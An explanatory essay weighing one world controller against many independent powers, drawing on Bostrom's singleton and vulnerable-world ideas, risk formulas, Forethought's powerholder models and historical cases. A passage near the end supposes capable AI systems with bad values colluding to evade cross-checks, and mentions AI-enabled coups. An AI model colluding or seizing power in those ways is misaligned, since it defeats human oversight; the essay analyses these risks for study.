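A civilization can be uniform or varied whether it has one controller or many. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the top row of this table uses rulers who were supreme in their own territory.

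| | Uniform | Varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One controller | France after 1685, when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism | The Ottoman Empire, where Christian and Jewish communities governed much of their own lives under their own religious law |
| Many controllers | Rich countries in March 2020, when most adopted the same pandemic restrictions within two weeks | Western Europe in 1685, with Catholic and Protestant states side by side |

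### Uniformity without a ruler

National governments have become surprisingly alike even though nobody is in charge of them all. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) predict that if explorers found an unknown society on an island, it would soon have the usual ministries, a census, a seat at the United Nations and an official commitment to economic development, whatever its history and customs. The more than 130 new states formed since 1945 have consistently declared that they follow the same model.

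Some of this copying was almost accidental. In the 1950s, UNESCO's statisticians needed comparable school enrollment figures, so they reported them for six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Over the following decades, many countries organized their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

The resemblance is partly superficial. As Meyer and colleagues point out, a poor country can create an education ministry much more easily than it can build schools. Two countries with nearly identical constitutions may therefore have quite different weaknesses.

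Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied pandemic restrictions in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Almost 80% of its members adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in 2020, although their populations, hospitals and numbers of infections differed widely. Governments acted faster when nearby countries had already acted, which suggests that they weren't simply responding to the same virus. Strong democracies were slower to impose restrictions, but their neighbors influenced them more.

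Copying may have been sensible when nobody knew what worked, but it probably led some countries to lock down too early or too late for their own circumstances. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, found that governments followed their neighbors when they tightened restrictions but not when they relaxed them. If a shared policy is a mistake, having many governments does not guarantee that the others will follow the first to drop it.

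### Bostrom's reply

A civilization can become uniform under many rulers, and it can also stay varied under one. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. His early message about the concept, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998), similarly explained that a singleton might have one mind or contain many.

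A superintelligent machine might rule so lightly that people hardly noticed it, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. It might deliberately create variety using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep those that do best. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy, which partly answers Hanson's worry that world government would rot.

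The best reply to the monoculture argument in its usual form is that one controller could rule a thousand dissimilar societies. Such a civilization would have the variety of a field of mixed crops, and the controller could also send help and useful inventions from one society to another.

A single controller would preserve diversity only if it wanted to. Bostrom suggests that a machine might increase internal diversity if this served its goals. But a bad ruler's goals might be better served by making everyone alike, so diversity is least likely under bad rulers, when its protection is most needed.

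Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a ruler who would want variety, or at least its intellectual benefits. This "superreflector" would tell advanced AI systems to make the best case for every known human value system, and to invent millions of new ones, in search of insights worth adopting. Forethought thinks this could replace having a powerful advocate for each rare set of values. But it guesses that only between one in 10 and one in 10,000 powerful people would do this. A world with many powerful people is therefore more likely to include a superreflector than a world with a single ruler.

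### One algorithm for all hiring

Critics of hiring by algorithm fear a monoculture in which every employer relies on the same software, which also raises the question of whether one decision-maker can keep the advantages of many. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject a quick inference from agriculture to hiring and assess three objections to such a system. They consider an extreme case, in which every firm uses the same ranking of candidates and no human takes part. If that case is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

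Critics most often object that a shared algorithm would shut some people out of work altogether, because anyone one firm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this is wrong if the number of jobs is fixed, because after the first firm hires its favorite, the next hires the runner-up, and so on down the list.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and we know nothing about how any algorithm will rank them. A shared algorithm could rank the three in six ways, and a particular candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so the chance of being left out is one in three either way.

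A shared algorithm could exclude a whole group, such as a race or gender. If every available algorithm ranks all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, whereas separate ones might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude an entire group, while separate ones could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan do not find either assumption obviously more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect with only one ranking to inspect.

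The objection about agency concerns people's power to improve their own prospects. If a single score follows applicants everywhere, they cannot learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm. They also have more reason to look for tricks that raise their score without making them better workers, because a successful trick works everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would take account of things people can change, such as education. Separate algorithms also have a drawback, since they reward people who can afford to send out many applications.

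Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Evaluators who make different mistakes have more information together than any one of them has alone. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than one shared algorithm of the same quality. But an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages the estimates of all the separate ones, did slightly better than the separate algorithms. An ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, while each firm with a separate algorithm uses only its own.

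Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. In the simulation, candidates' true quality had a standard deviation of 1, and each algorithm's error had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten such algorithms reduces the error to

0.5/√10 = 0.16.

If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the portfolio formula would give 0.37 instead. Hedden and Raghavan expect real algorithms to make correlated errors, because they learn from overlapping data and read the same résumés. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of an ensemble, but they also weaken the case for separate algorithms.

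A shared algorithm can also stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a platform may rank the candidate low and stop showing the profile, so nobody finds out that the candidate is good. Hedden and Raghavan model the problem as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, where each player picks the machine with the better record so far. Players who all shared one record failed more often to identify the better machine than players divided into groups with separate records. An unlucky start could lead everyone sharing a record to abandon the better machine, but it was less likely that every group would have such a start.

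Hiring forces some experimentation because firms cannot all employ the same person. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms still did better than a shared one of equal quality. An ensemble chose much better workers than either, and produced about as much knowledge of who the best candidates were as the separate algorithms did.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that algorithmic monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. But they doubt that ensembling is practical. Combining the judgments of hiring managers at many firms would require asking each manager for an opinion, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

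### From hiring to government

The benefit of pooling information should carry over to government. A world government that drew on the experience of a thousand societies could make better decisions, on average, than any one of them could alone. But the societies have to form their judgments separately. If they all take their opinions from the center, averaging those opinions just reproduces the center's opinion.

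Government is also more like the slot machines than like hiring, because any number of societies can adopt the same policy, but only one firm can hire a particular worker. If all societies copied whichever policy had the best record so far, a few unlucky early trials could make them all abandon a better one. A controller could prevent this by ordering some societies to try policies that look worse, though the people living there might reasonably object.

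The reassuring answer about exclusion does not apply to civilizations, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. When a hiring algorithm makes a mistake, the wrong person gets the job, but the job is still filled. The number of successful societies is not fixed, so one mistaken policy could ruin them all.

Firms can also abandon a shared algorithm. A firm that finds good workers whom the algorithm overlooks gains an advantage over its competitors, and Hedden and Raghavan rely on this incentive to limit the damage. They cite a mathematical result that when firms are free to choose, they reach an outcome at least half as good as the best possible one. A province under a single controller may not have that freedom.

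Finally, Hedden and Raghavan mostly measure how good the hired workers are on average, while the monoculture argument concerns the chance of losing everything, which can be high even when the average is very good. An ensemble might rank workers better than any separate algorithm, but it is still one algorithm, so tampering with the step that combines the scores would give every firm a bad ranking at once.

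### When the controller itself fails

The chance of total failure under one controller has two parts. Let *c* be the chance that the controller fails in some period, either by going bad or by making an error that ruins every society beneath it. If it does not fail, each of the *n* societies may still fail by itself, with probability *p*. When these failures are independent, the chance that everything fails is

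c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Suppose that the controller has a 5% chance of failing in a given century and that there are ten societies, each with a 10% chance. The chance of total failure is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0500000001,

or almost exactly 5%. The table gives the result for other numbers of societies, and for a much safer controller.

| Number of societies | No controller | Controller with a 0.1% chance of failing | Controller with a 5% chance of failing |
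| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 5% |

The internal variety Bostrom describes does help. If all the societies under the less reliable controller were alike and failed together, they would count as one society, and the chance of total failure would be 14.5%. Having two or three dissimilar societies removes most of the avoidable risk, but even a million more could not bring the chance of total failure below 5%. That remaining risk comes from the controller and is what investors call systematic risk.

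The risk also accumulates. If the controller's chance of failure stayed at 5% a century, it would have a 40% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. At 0.1% a century, that chance would be about 1%. Making the controller safer is therefore far more valuable than adding societies for a singleton that might last indefinitely.

The column without a controller leaves out dangers that could strike all the societies at once, such as a war between them, so it is too optimistic as a picture of the real world. The table shows only that internal variety can't remove a failure in the controller, not that a divided world would be safer.

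### What makes the controller more likely to fail

The controller chooses which varieties survive, and it may choose badly. China's government has experimented with policies on a scale few others can match. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identified 633 policy experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry tries a policy in a few places, then extends it to the whole country or quietly lets it lapse.

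Test sites are officially supposed to be representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the relevant policy area during a trial, and the extra spending did not continue when the policy went national. Politicians with better prospects of promotion tried especially hard.

Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully correct for these distortions. When a test site received a windfall from land sales during a trial, the government was more likely to adopt the policy nationally, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. After a national rollout, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than other places did.

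These experiments are still a point in favor of central control. Many scholars consider them an important reason for China's economic rise, and nearly half of the policies never went national, which may have spared the country some serious mistakes. But the variety is temporary. Once the center picks a winner, every province gets the same policy, including any flaw that didn't show up in the trial. The center can also cut back on trials. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020, partly because some ministries took more direct control of their local offices.

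A controller can also end the variety it has allowed. In 1598, Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which allowed French Protestants (Huguenots) to worship in specified places and hold public office. He declared the edict perpetual and irrevocable. In separate letters, he granted the Huguenots fortified towns and money for their defense.

Louis XIII withdrew these letters in 1629, after a religious civil war, and the Huguenots could no longer defend the rights they still had. Louis XIV revoked the edict itself in 1685. He gave Protestant ministers two weeks to convert or leave the country, and forbade other Protestants to leave.

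About 200,000 Huguenots fled anyway (Hornung 2014, *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*). Between 16,000 and 20,000 settled in Brandenburg-Prussia, whose Protestant ruler had invited them. French Protestantism survived abroad because Louis controlled only France. Under a singleton, the same decision would have left the Huguenots with nowhere to go.

France formally had one controller throughout those 87 years, and for most of that time it also had two religions. A count of its religions in 1680 would have shown the variety that Bostrom recommends, but that variety depended on the king's permission. The important question for the formula is whether a society could survive if the controller turned against it.

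A ruler may also fail to notice mistakes. Forethought suggests that a dictator could end up surrounded by "yes-men" who depend on him completely and will not argue forcefully for other values. His thousand societies might disagree about everything else but all agree that he was right. He would then learn little from their variety, even if he sincerely wanted to.

### What makes the controller safer

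Checks can catch an error before it reaches everyone. If a court stops four out of five of the controller's ruinous decisions, a 5% chance of failure becomes 1%. This works only if the judges don't make the same mistakes as the controller. If the controller picks judges who share its opinions, they will probably approve the decisions that most need stopping.

In a democratic singleton, courts and elections would be parts of the single agency at the top. They would make the agency less likely to go wrong as a whole, but a government that took control of all of them would have no outside rival.

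A fast, coordinated response also helps, but how much depends on the kind of danger. If the controller rescues one failing society, it lowers *p*, which hardly changes the chance of total failure when there are ten societies. If it stops a pandemic that would have ruined them all, it removes a shared danger that variety might not have stopped. But if the controller can send orders everywhere in a day, its mistakes can spread just as quickly.

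A reserve can still offer protection after the controller fails, as long as the controller cannot reach it. Suppose the reserve is an independent society with a 50% chance of surviving a disaster and being able to rebuild everything else. If its survival does not depend on the controller, a permanent loss requires both the controller and the reserve to fail, so the chance of one falls from 5% to 2.5%. If a failed controller would also destroy the reserve, the chance stays at 5%. Once there are a few varied societies, adding even an unreliable reserve beyond the controller's reach gives more protection than adding any number of societies under its control.

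A sealed archive or seed bank might survive through secrecy or neglect, but values and institutions are hard to revive without people who still practice them. The best reserve would therefore be a living society. However, a ruler with an independent society within reach is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A world government that left one society truly independent would give up some control in exchange for a safeguard against its own failure.

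Bostrom allows that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A colony that far away would be safe from a failed controller on Earth, but it could not send help. A useful reserve has to be within reach, as the Cavendish plants in botanical gardens were.

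## How many independent powers would be safest?

A society beyond a controller's reach can serve as a reserve only if it does not destroy everyone else first. Investors seldom face a comparable risk, because when one company in a portfolio goes bankrupt, they usually lose only the money they put into it. But a society with a sufficiently destructive weapon could destroy all the others along with itself. Each additional independent power would then add a possible cause of ruin as well as a possible survivor.

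Let *q* be the chance that a particular power destroys everyone in some period. If *n* powers behave independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance of universal ruin is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This grows with *n*. When *q* is small, it is roughly n × q, so ten powers are almost ten times as dangerous as one. The arithmetic in the opening section gave the opposite result because in that case everything was lost only if every region failed.

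### Three powers or ten?

Real powers could fail in both ways. As an invented example, give each power a 10% chance per century of a failure confined to itself and a 0.1% chance of one that destroys everyone. Civilization survives if nobody destroys it and at least one power avoids a failure of its own, so the chance of losing everything is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ(1 − 0.1ⁿ).

| Number of powers | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys everyone | Total risk |
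| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

Three powers are safest, but four are almost as safe. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second power. Ten powers are still about ten times safer than one, and the risk would exceed that of a single power only with 107 or more.

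If *p* is the chance of a confined failure, adding one more power to *n* lowers the chance that all fail separately by pⁿ(1 − p) and raises the chance of universal ruin by about *q*. Adding a power is worthwhile as long as the reduction is larger than the increase. A third power lowers the first risk by 0.9 percentage points and raises the second by 0.1. A fourth lowers the first by only 0.09 points, which is less than the 0.1 it adds to the second.

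The next table shows the safest number for other inputs, with the total risk at that number in parentheses.

| Chance that a power destroys everyone | If confined failures have a 10% chance | If confined failures have a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 powers (3.0%) | 6 powers (7.3%) |
| 0.1% | 3 powers (0.4%) | 9 powers (1.1%) |
| 0.01% | 4 powers (0.05%) | 13 powers (0.14%) |

The safest number of powers changes slowly. Making every power ten times less likely to destroy the world raises that number from three to four in the 10% column, but cuts the total risk by a factor of eight. So making powers less dangerous matters much more than getting their number exactly right, provided there are at least two or three.

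### What correlation does

All these figures assume that the powers fail independently. If the powers are so alike that their confined failures always coincide, the extra ones provide no protection but can still destroy everyone. The total risk is then 10.1% with one power, 10.3% with three and 10.9% with ten. By this measure, a world divided into many similar states would be slightly worse than a unified one.

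A partial overlap does less damage. If 1 percentage point of each power's 10% risk comes from a shock that hits everyone, three is still the safest number, but the total risk with three is 1.4% instead of 0.4%.

Correlation between the destructive failures has the opposite effect. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. If the calculations had been wrong, the first country to test a bomb would have killed everyone, however many others were waiting to try. But after one safe test, other countries could repeat it without running that risk. If the 0.1% dangers in the example were all of this kind, their combined risk would stay at 0.1% for any number of powers,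 and ten would be safer than three.

Three powers form three pairs that could go to war, while ten powers form 45. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of fighting a war that destroyed everyone, the risk would be 0.3% with three powers and 4.4% with ten. Alliances and large rivalries make real wars more complicated than this, but the calculation gives one reason to worry about having many heavily armed states.

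Trade can also turn a local failure into a general one. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* applies the formula above to a system that needs all its components, each with its own failure rate. An old family farm depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and it could often borrow from the neighbors when it was in trouble. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of them can affect farms across a whole economy. If ten powers each supplied something vital that nobody else could make, and each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of a general breakdown would be 65%.

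Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. This assumes that people keep choosing efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, that resources do not become abundant enough for plenty of backups, and that weaknesses stay hard to find. Computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to survive failures. The hypothesis is speculative, but the mechanism matters for counting powers, because ten governments that cannot feed their people without each other should not count as ten that could survive independently.

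### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

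His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the crimes that almost everyone abhors.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
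- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Civilization could recover from many disasters of that size, so his hypothesis covers more than the permanent loss described in the monoculture argument.

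In his main thought experiment, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on physics research would fail, because somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. People were lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

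Easy bombs are one of four vulnerabilities that Bostrom distinguishes. The number of independent powers matters in a different way for each.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Whose number matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | People who can get the technology |
| Safe first strike | Whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | States that can attack |
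| Worse global warming | Small harms add up to a disaster | Everyone who gains by contributing |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment has a hidden, fatal side effect | Nobody's in particular, since even well-coordinated powers would have gone ahead |

If bombs are easy to make, *n* is the number of people who can make them rather than the number of governments. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy the world if they could. Suppose one person in a million was willing, and a technology let anyone with access do it alone. The risk would be about 0.1% if a thousand specialists had access and 63% if a million people did. Merging two hundred countries into one would not change the number of people with access.

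A world government would help here mainly by policing people everywhere. If each of two hundred independent states had a 99% chance of stopping every such attack from its territory, the chance that at least one would fail would be 87%. Bostrom thinks reliable protection against dangers between states, such as a first strike or pollution, requires effective global governance, because a state that controls its own citizens perfectly can still attack its neighbors or refuse to sign a treaty.

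He concludes that gentler measures would not work as general solutions. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons even if it meant destroying civilization, would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by perhaps 5 or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in the worst cases a single willing user is enough. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research while speeding up protective technology would buy time, but some weapons may never have a good defense.

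The remaining option is very intensive policing. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor for suspicious activity. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

He argues that if a black ball is coming, a world without global surveillance and governance will probably not survive it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't argue that governments should build these powers now. He says almost nothing about their dangers, which he considers well known.

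### Weighing extinction against tyranny

*Singleton*, a post about the risks and benefits of one world government, argues that such a government would probably reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and new technologies. But it also counts a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk, since such a regime could permanently curtail what humanity might achieve.

If a divided world has a 5% chance of destroying itself and a world government would cut this to 1%, the government is worth having only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below about 4%. This assumes tyranny is as bad as extinction. Someone who considers it half as bad would accept up to about 8%. The 4-point reduction in risk is as much a guess as the chance of tyranny, and a small change in either can reverse the answer.

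*Singleton* concludes from this that showing that a transparent world government would be safer than a secretive one does not settle whether we should want a world government. The difference matters to that decision only if a transparent world government would be better than a divided world and a secretive one would be worse.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that unification might not bring the expected safety. Conflicts between states could become civil wars, wars of secession or terrorism within one state. A world government would also rule a more diverse population than any present government does. If the reader is right, counting one power instead of two hundred would underestimate the number of groups that might start a war.

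Surveillance might even create some of the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel shows that such a motive is imaginable, but it isn't evidence of how common the motive is.

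If repression tripled the number of people willing to destroy civilization, a police force that stopped half of them would still leave more attackers than before, while one that stopped 90% would leave fewer. By Bostrom's own reasoning, though, the exact size of the group matters less than whether anyone evades the police. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, not as a refutation. Besides resisting totalitarian movements, he recommends mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can recognize a dangerous technology before anyone invents it.

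### The case for fragmented power

People who favor fragmented power share Bostrom's fear of mass destruction but see concentrated power as the source of the danger. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and powerful AI are dangerous because they let an individual or small group do enormous harm. If no group is strong enough to dominate or destroy the world, neither a wicked leader nor a careless mistake can ruin everyone. They would even tolerate a malevolent AI as long as it had little power. They accept that fragmentation has drawbacks, just as democracies accept slow decisions and engineers buy spare servers.

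The two sides disagree mostly about how much power it takes to destroy the world. The formula at the start of this section held *q* constant as *n* grew, but dividing the world's resources could leave each power too weak to do much damage. If a doomsday weapon required a fifth of the world's industry, each of three equal powers could build one, but ten equal powers could build one only if some of them joined forces. If the weapon required only glass, metal and a battery, dividing the world's industry would not reduce the risk.

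Nuclear weapons fall between these extremes. They cost so much that only nine states have them, by Bostrom's count, and no private group is thought to have had one. Fragmentation is safest when attacks stay expensive and defenses are cheap. Some people who want power widely spread in the long run therefore accept stronger central control until better defenses arrive.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) applies a similar idea to long-term scenarios, in which societies with more distributed governance have more backups and flexibility, so they either avoid collapse or recover from it fairly quickly. This benefit is assumed in the scenarios rather than produced by them, though the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on overlapping authorities supports the assumption. The assumption also concerns a society's ability to absorb a shock, not the danger that one authority will attack the rest.

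The same trade-off arises in a world with several very capable AI systems. If each of four systems independently has an even chance of having good values, there is a 94% chance that at least one is good and the same chance that at least one is bad. Having four helps only if the good ones can restrain the bad ones. Supporters of a "multipolar" world, one with several centers of power, hope that people who could not defeat one of these systems alone might still decide a conflict between two of them by taking a side. They also expect AI systems of unrelated design to be less likely to collude when people use one to check another.

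Their opponents worry about races that no participant wants but none can safely leave. AI agents might help by finding agreements among many parties and checking that everyone keeps them. But advanced AI could also weaken the ordinary reasons for tolerance. If a group can run its whole economy with machines, it no longer needs to trade with people whose values it dislikes.

### Forethought's model of moral diversity

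Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, used an April 2026 model to estimate a much larger best number of "powerholders", roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000. The estimate assumes they differ from one another about as much as two random people do today.

This doesn't contradict the answer of three powers, because the two calculations count different things. The example above counts powers that can survive or cause a catastrophe. Forethought counts people who share control of the future, and asks how many would bring the world closest to its best possible outcome. A million powerholders could all be citizens of one world democracy, which would be a single power in the example above.

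The main model has three types of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The model treats their values as correct.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers would be happy with a good human society in the Milky Way and care little about anything farther away.

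Most powerholders are easygoers. When the resources of space are auctioned, they bid for the nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them, so with *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, it would achieve 75% of that value, even if there were also thousands of easygoers.

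With very few powerholders, there will probably be no bodhisattva, so each additional powerholder is another chance to get one. Once there are enough powerholders to expect several bodhisattvas and rivals, the average result stops improving. The table uses Forethought's illustrative rates of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The last column adds a fourth type, a destroyer, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. The column assumes one destroyer per million people, the middle of a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

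| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

With destroyers included, the best number of powers in this example is about 27,000, falling to about 5,500 at the highest destroyer rate in the range and rising to 50,000 at the lowest. Forethought averages over the range and gets about 10,000. It calls the range a wild guess and thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy everything, for example by triggering a physical process that consumes the universe. The other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system.

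The share of people who are bodhisattvas is almost as uncertain. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses, for strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting on values and the right moral starting point, and gets anything from one person in four to one in a million. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders has a similar chance of bringing in the first bodhisattva. In the model, each increase therefore adds about the same value, up to a plateau between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

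If more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would achieve little. Having many powerholders could still help by making it worthwhile to pay for moral public goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines these as things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

A person might value a dollar spent on such a good only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private wish, and so wouldn't pay for it alone. But if 5,000 such people each agreed to give a dollar, each would get what they consider five dollars' worth of value for one dollar. With fewer than a thousand people, no such agreement would be worthwhile. Forethought guesses that people might value these goods anywhere from as much as their private wishes to a millionth as much, so this benefit also levels off at around a million powerholders. Getting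 the benefit requires a government or some other way to make deals among huge numbers of people.

Moral argument needs fewer people. Increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100 gives most of the benefit of having equals who disagree with each other, provided they talk to one another.

Forethought thinks the best number of independent powers is probably higher than its models suggest. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it, and the likelihood that those who seize it have worse values than average. They also assume that twice the resources in good hands do twice as much good, and Forethought expects dropping this assumption would strengthen the case for diversity. The models' results also depend heavily on guesses.

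The practical conclusion is more certain than the exact range. In these models, reducing eight billion powerholders to a million would lose little, while reducing them to a handful would lose nearly everything. Forethought therefore considers AI-enabled coups by small groups a more important danger than more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

### Does a smaller group change the average?

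A small group of powerholders is less likely to include anyone with the right values. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) hope that people with different values can trade. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians spread happiness to distant galaxies. But for good values to benefit from such a trade, someone who holds them must have some power.

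A reader called OscarD pointed out that this is only half of the effect. If the group is chosen at random, a small one is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of good people. Suppose 10% of humanity has good values. With one random ruler, people with good values have a 10% chance of holding all the power and a 90% chance of holding none. With a thousand random rulers, they would hold close to 10% of it. Their average share is the same in both cases, but it varies much less with a thousand rulers.

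Whether this variance matters depends on how much good a given share of power can do. The table shows the average value of the future under three assumptions, again supposing that 10% of the population has good values.

| Number of powerholders | Value equals the share | Value is the square root of the share | Value is the square of the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 1.9% |
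| 100 | 10% | 31% | 1.1% |

If value is proportional to the share of power in good hands, the number of powerholders makes no difference. If value rises less than proportionally (a concave relationship, such as a square root), the first bit of power in good hands does the most good, so a larger group is better. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument. Trade could make the relationship concave by letting a small group buy what others hardly want, as the bodhisattvas do with distant galaxies.

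If value rises more than proportionally with the share of power in good hands, concentrating power is better on average. This could happen if good people can achieve little while others are able to spoil the result, as with doomsday weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that one group might threaten to create something another group finds terrible unless it gets more resources. Carrying out such threats could cost the future much of its value or make it worse than nothing. The harm from a small share of power in bad hands might then equal the benefit from a small share in good hands.

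In a related reply to OscarD, Moorhouse argued that adding actors could increase the expected harm along with the good, because people who think each additional good matters less than the last often don't think the same about harms. He also suggested, more tentatively, that having more actors might help even when value is proportional to resources, because each would have more possible trading partners.

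The weakest assumption in this argument is that rulers are selected at random, since people who seize power are unlikely to be typical. If only 2% of successful plotters had good values, rule by one of them would lower the average from 10% to 2% and raise the variance. Plotters also tend to choose colleagues who agree with them, so a ruling group of ten may bring little more diversity than a single ruler.

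## What does the record of unified and divided societies show?

The formula for total failure under one controller depends on how often controllers fail. We can't get that rate from history because no government has ruled the whole world, but many governments have made decisions for large territories. Their record includes the deadliest famine ever known and some of the fastest economic growth. Divided regions have also had catastrophes, mostly wars.

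### German scientific forestry

In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and other German states began to replace mixed woodland with a single species. In *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott makes this the first of many examples of states trying to remake nature or society by plan. The foresters chose Norway spruce because it produced the most timber in the least time, according to *Book Review* (Alexander, 2017). The trees stood in evenly spaced rows, so an official could count and measure the trunks and predict the harvest.

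The foresters removed everything that made a forest hard to measure, including the undergrowth and the other tree species. Some of this had been useful in ways the accounts didn't record, such as slowing the spread of pests. The first crop grew well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The second failed disastrously as pests spread through the identical stands, according to *Seeing Like a State* (2025), an online summary of Scott's argument. Irish potato farmers could see their crop fail within a season, but spruce takes most of a century to mature, so the people who planned the first planting died before anyone could see the mistake.

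Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads Scott's book as an attack on overconfident planning combined with the power of the modern state. Scott does not object to forestry science as such. Villagers knew a good deal about how their forest worked, but they could not overrule the planners. Foresters in Southeast Asia copied the same principles from Germany, which later caused ecological damage there.

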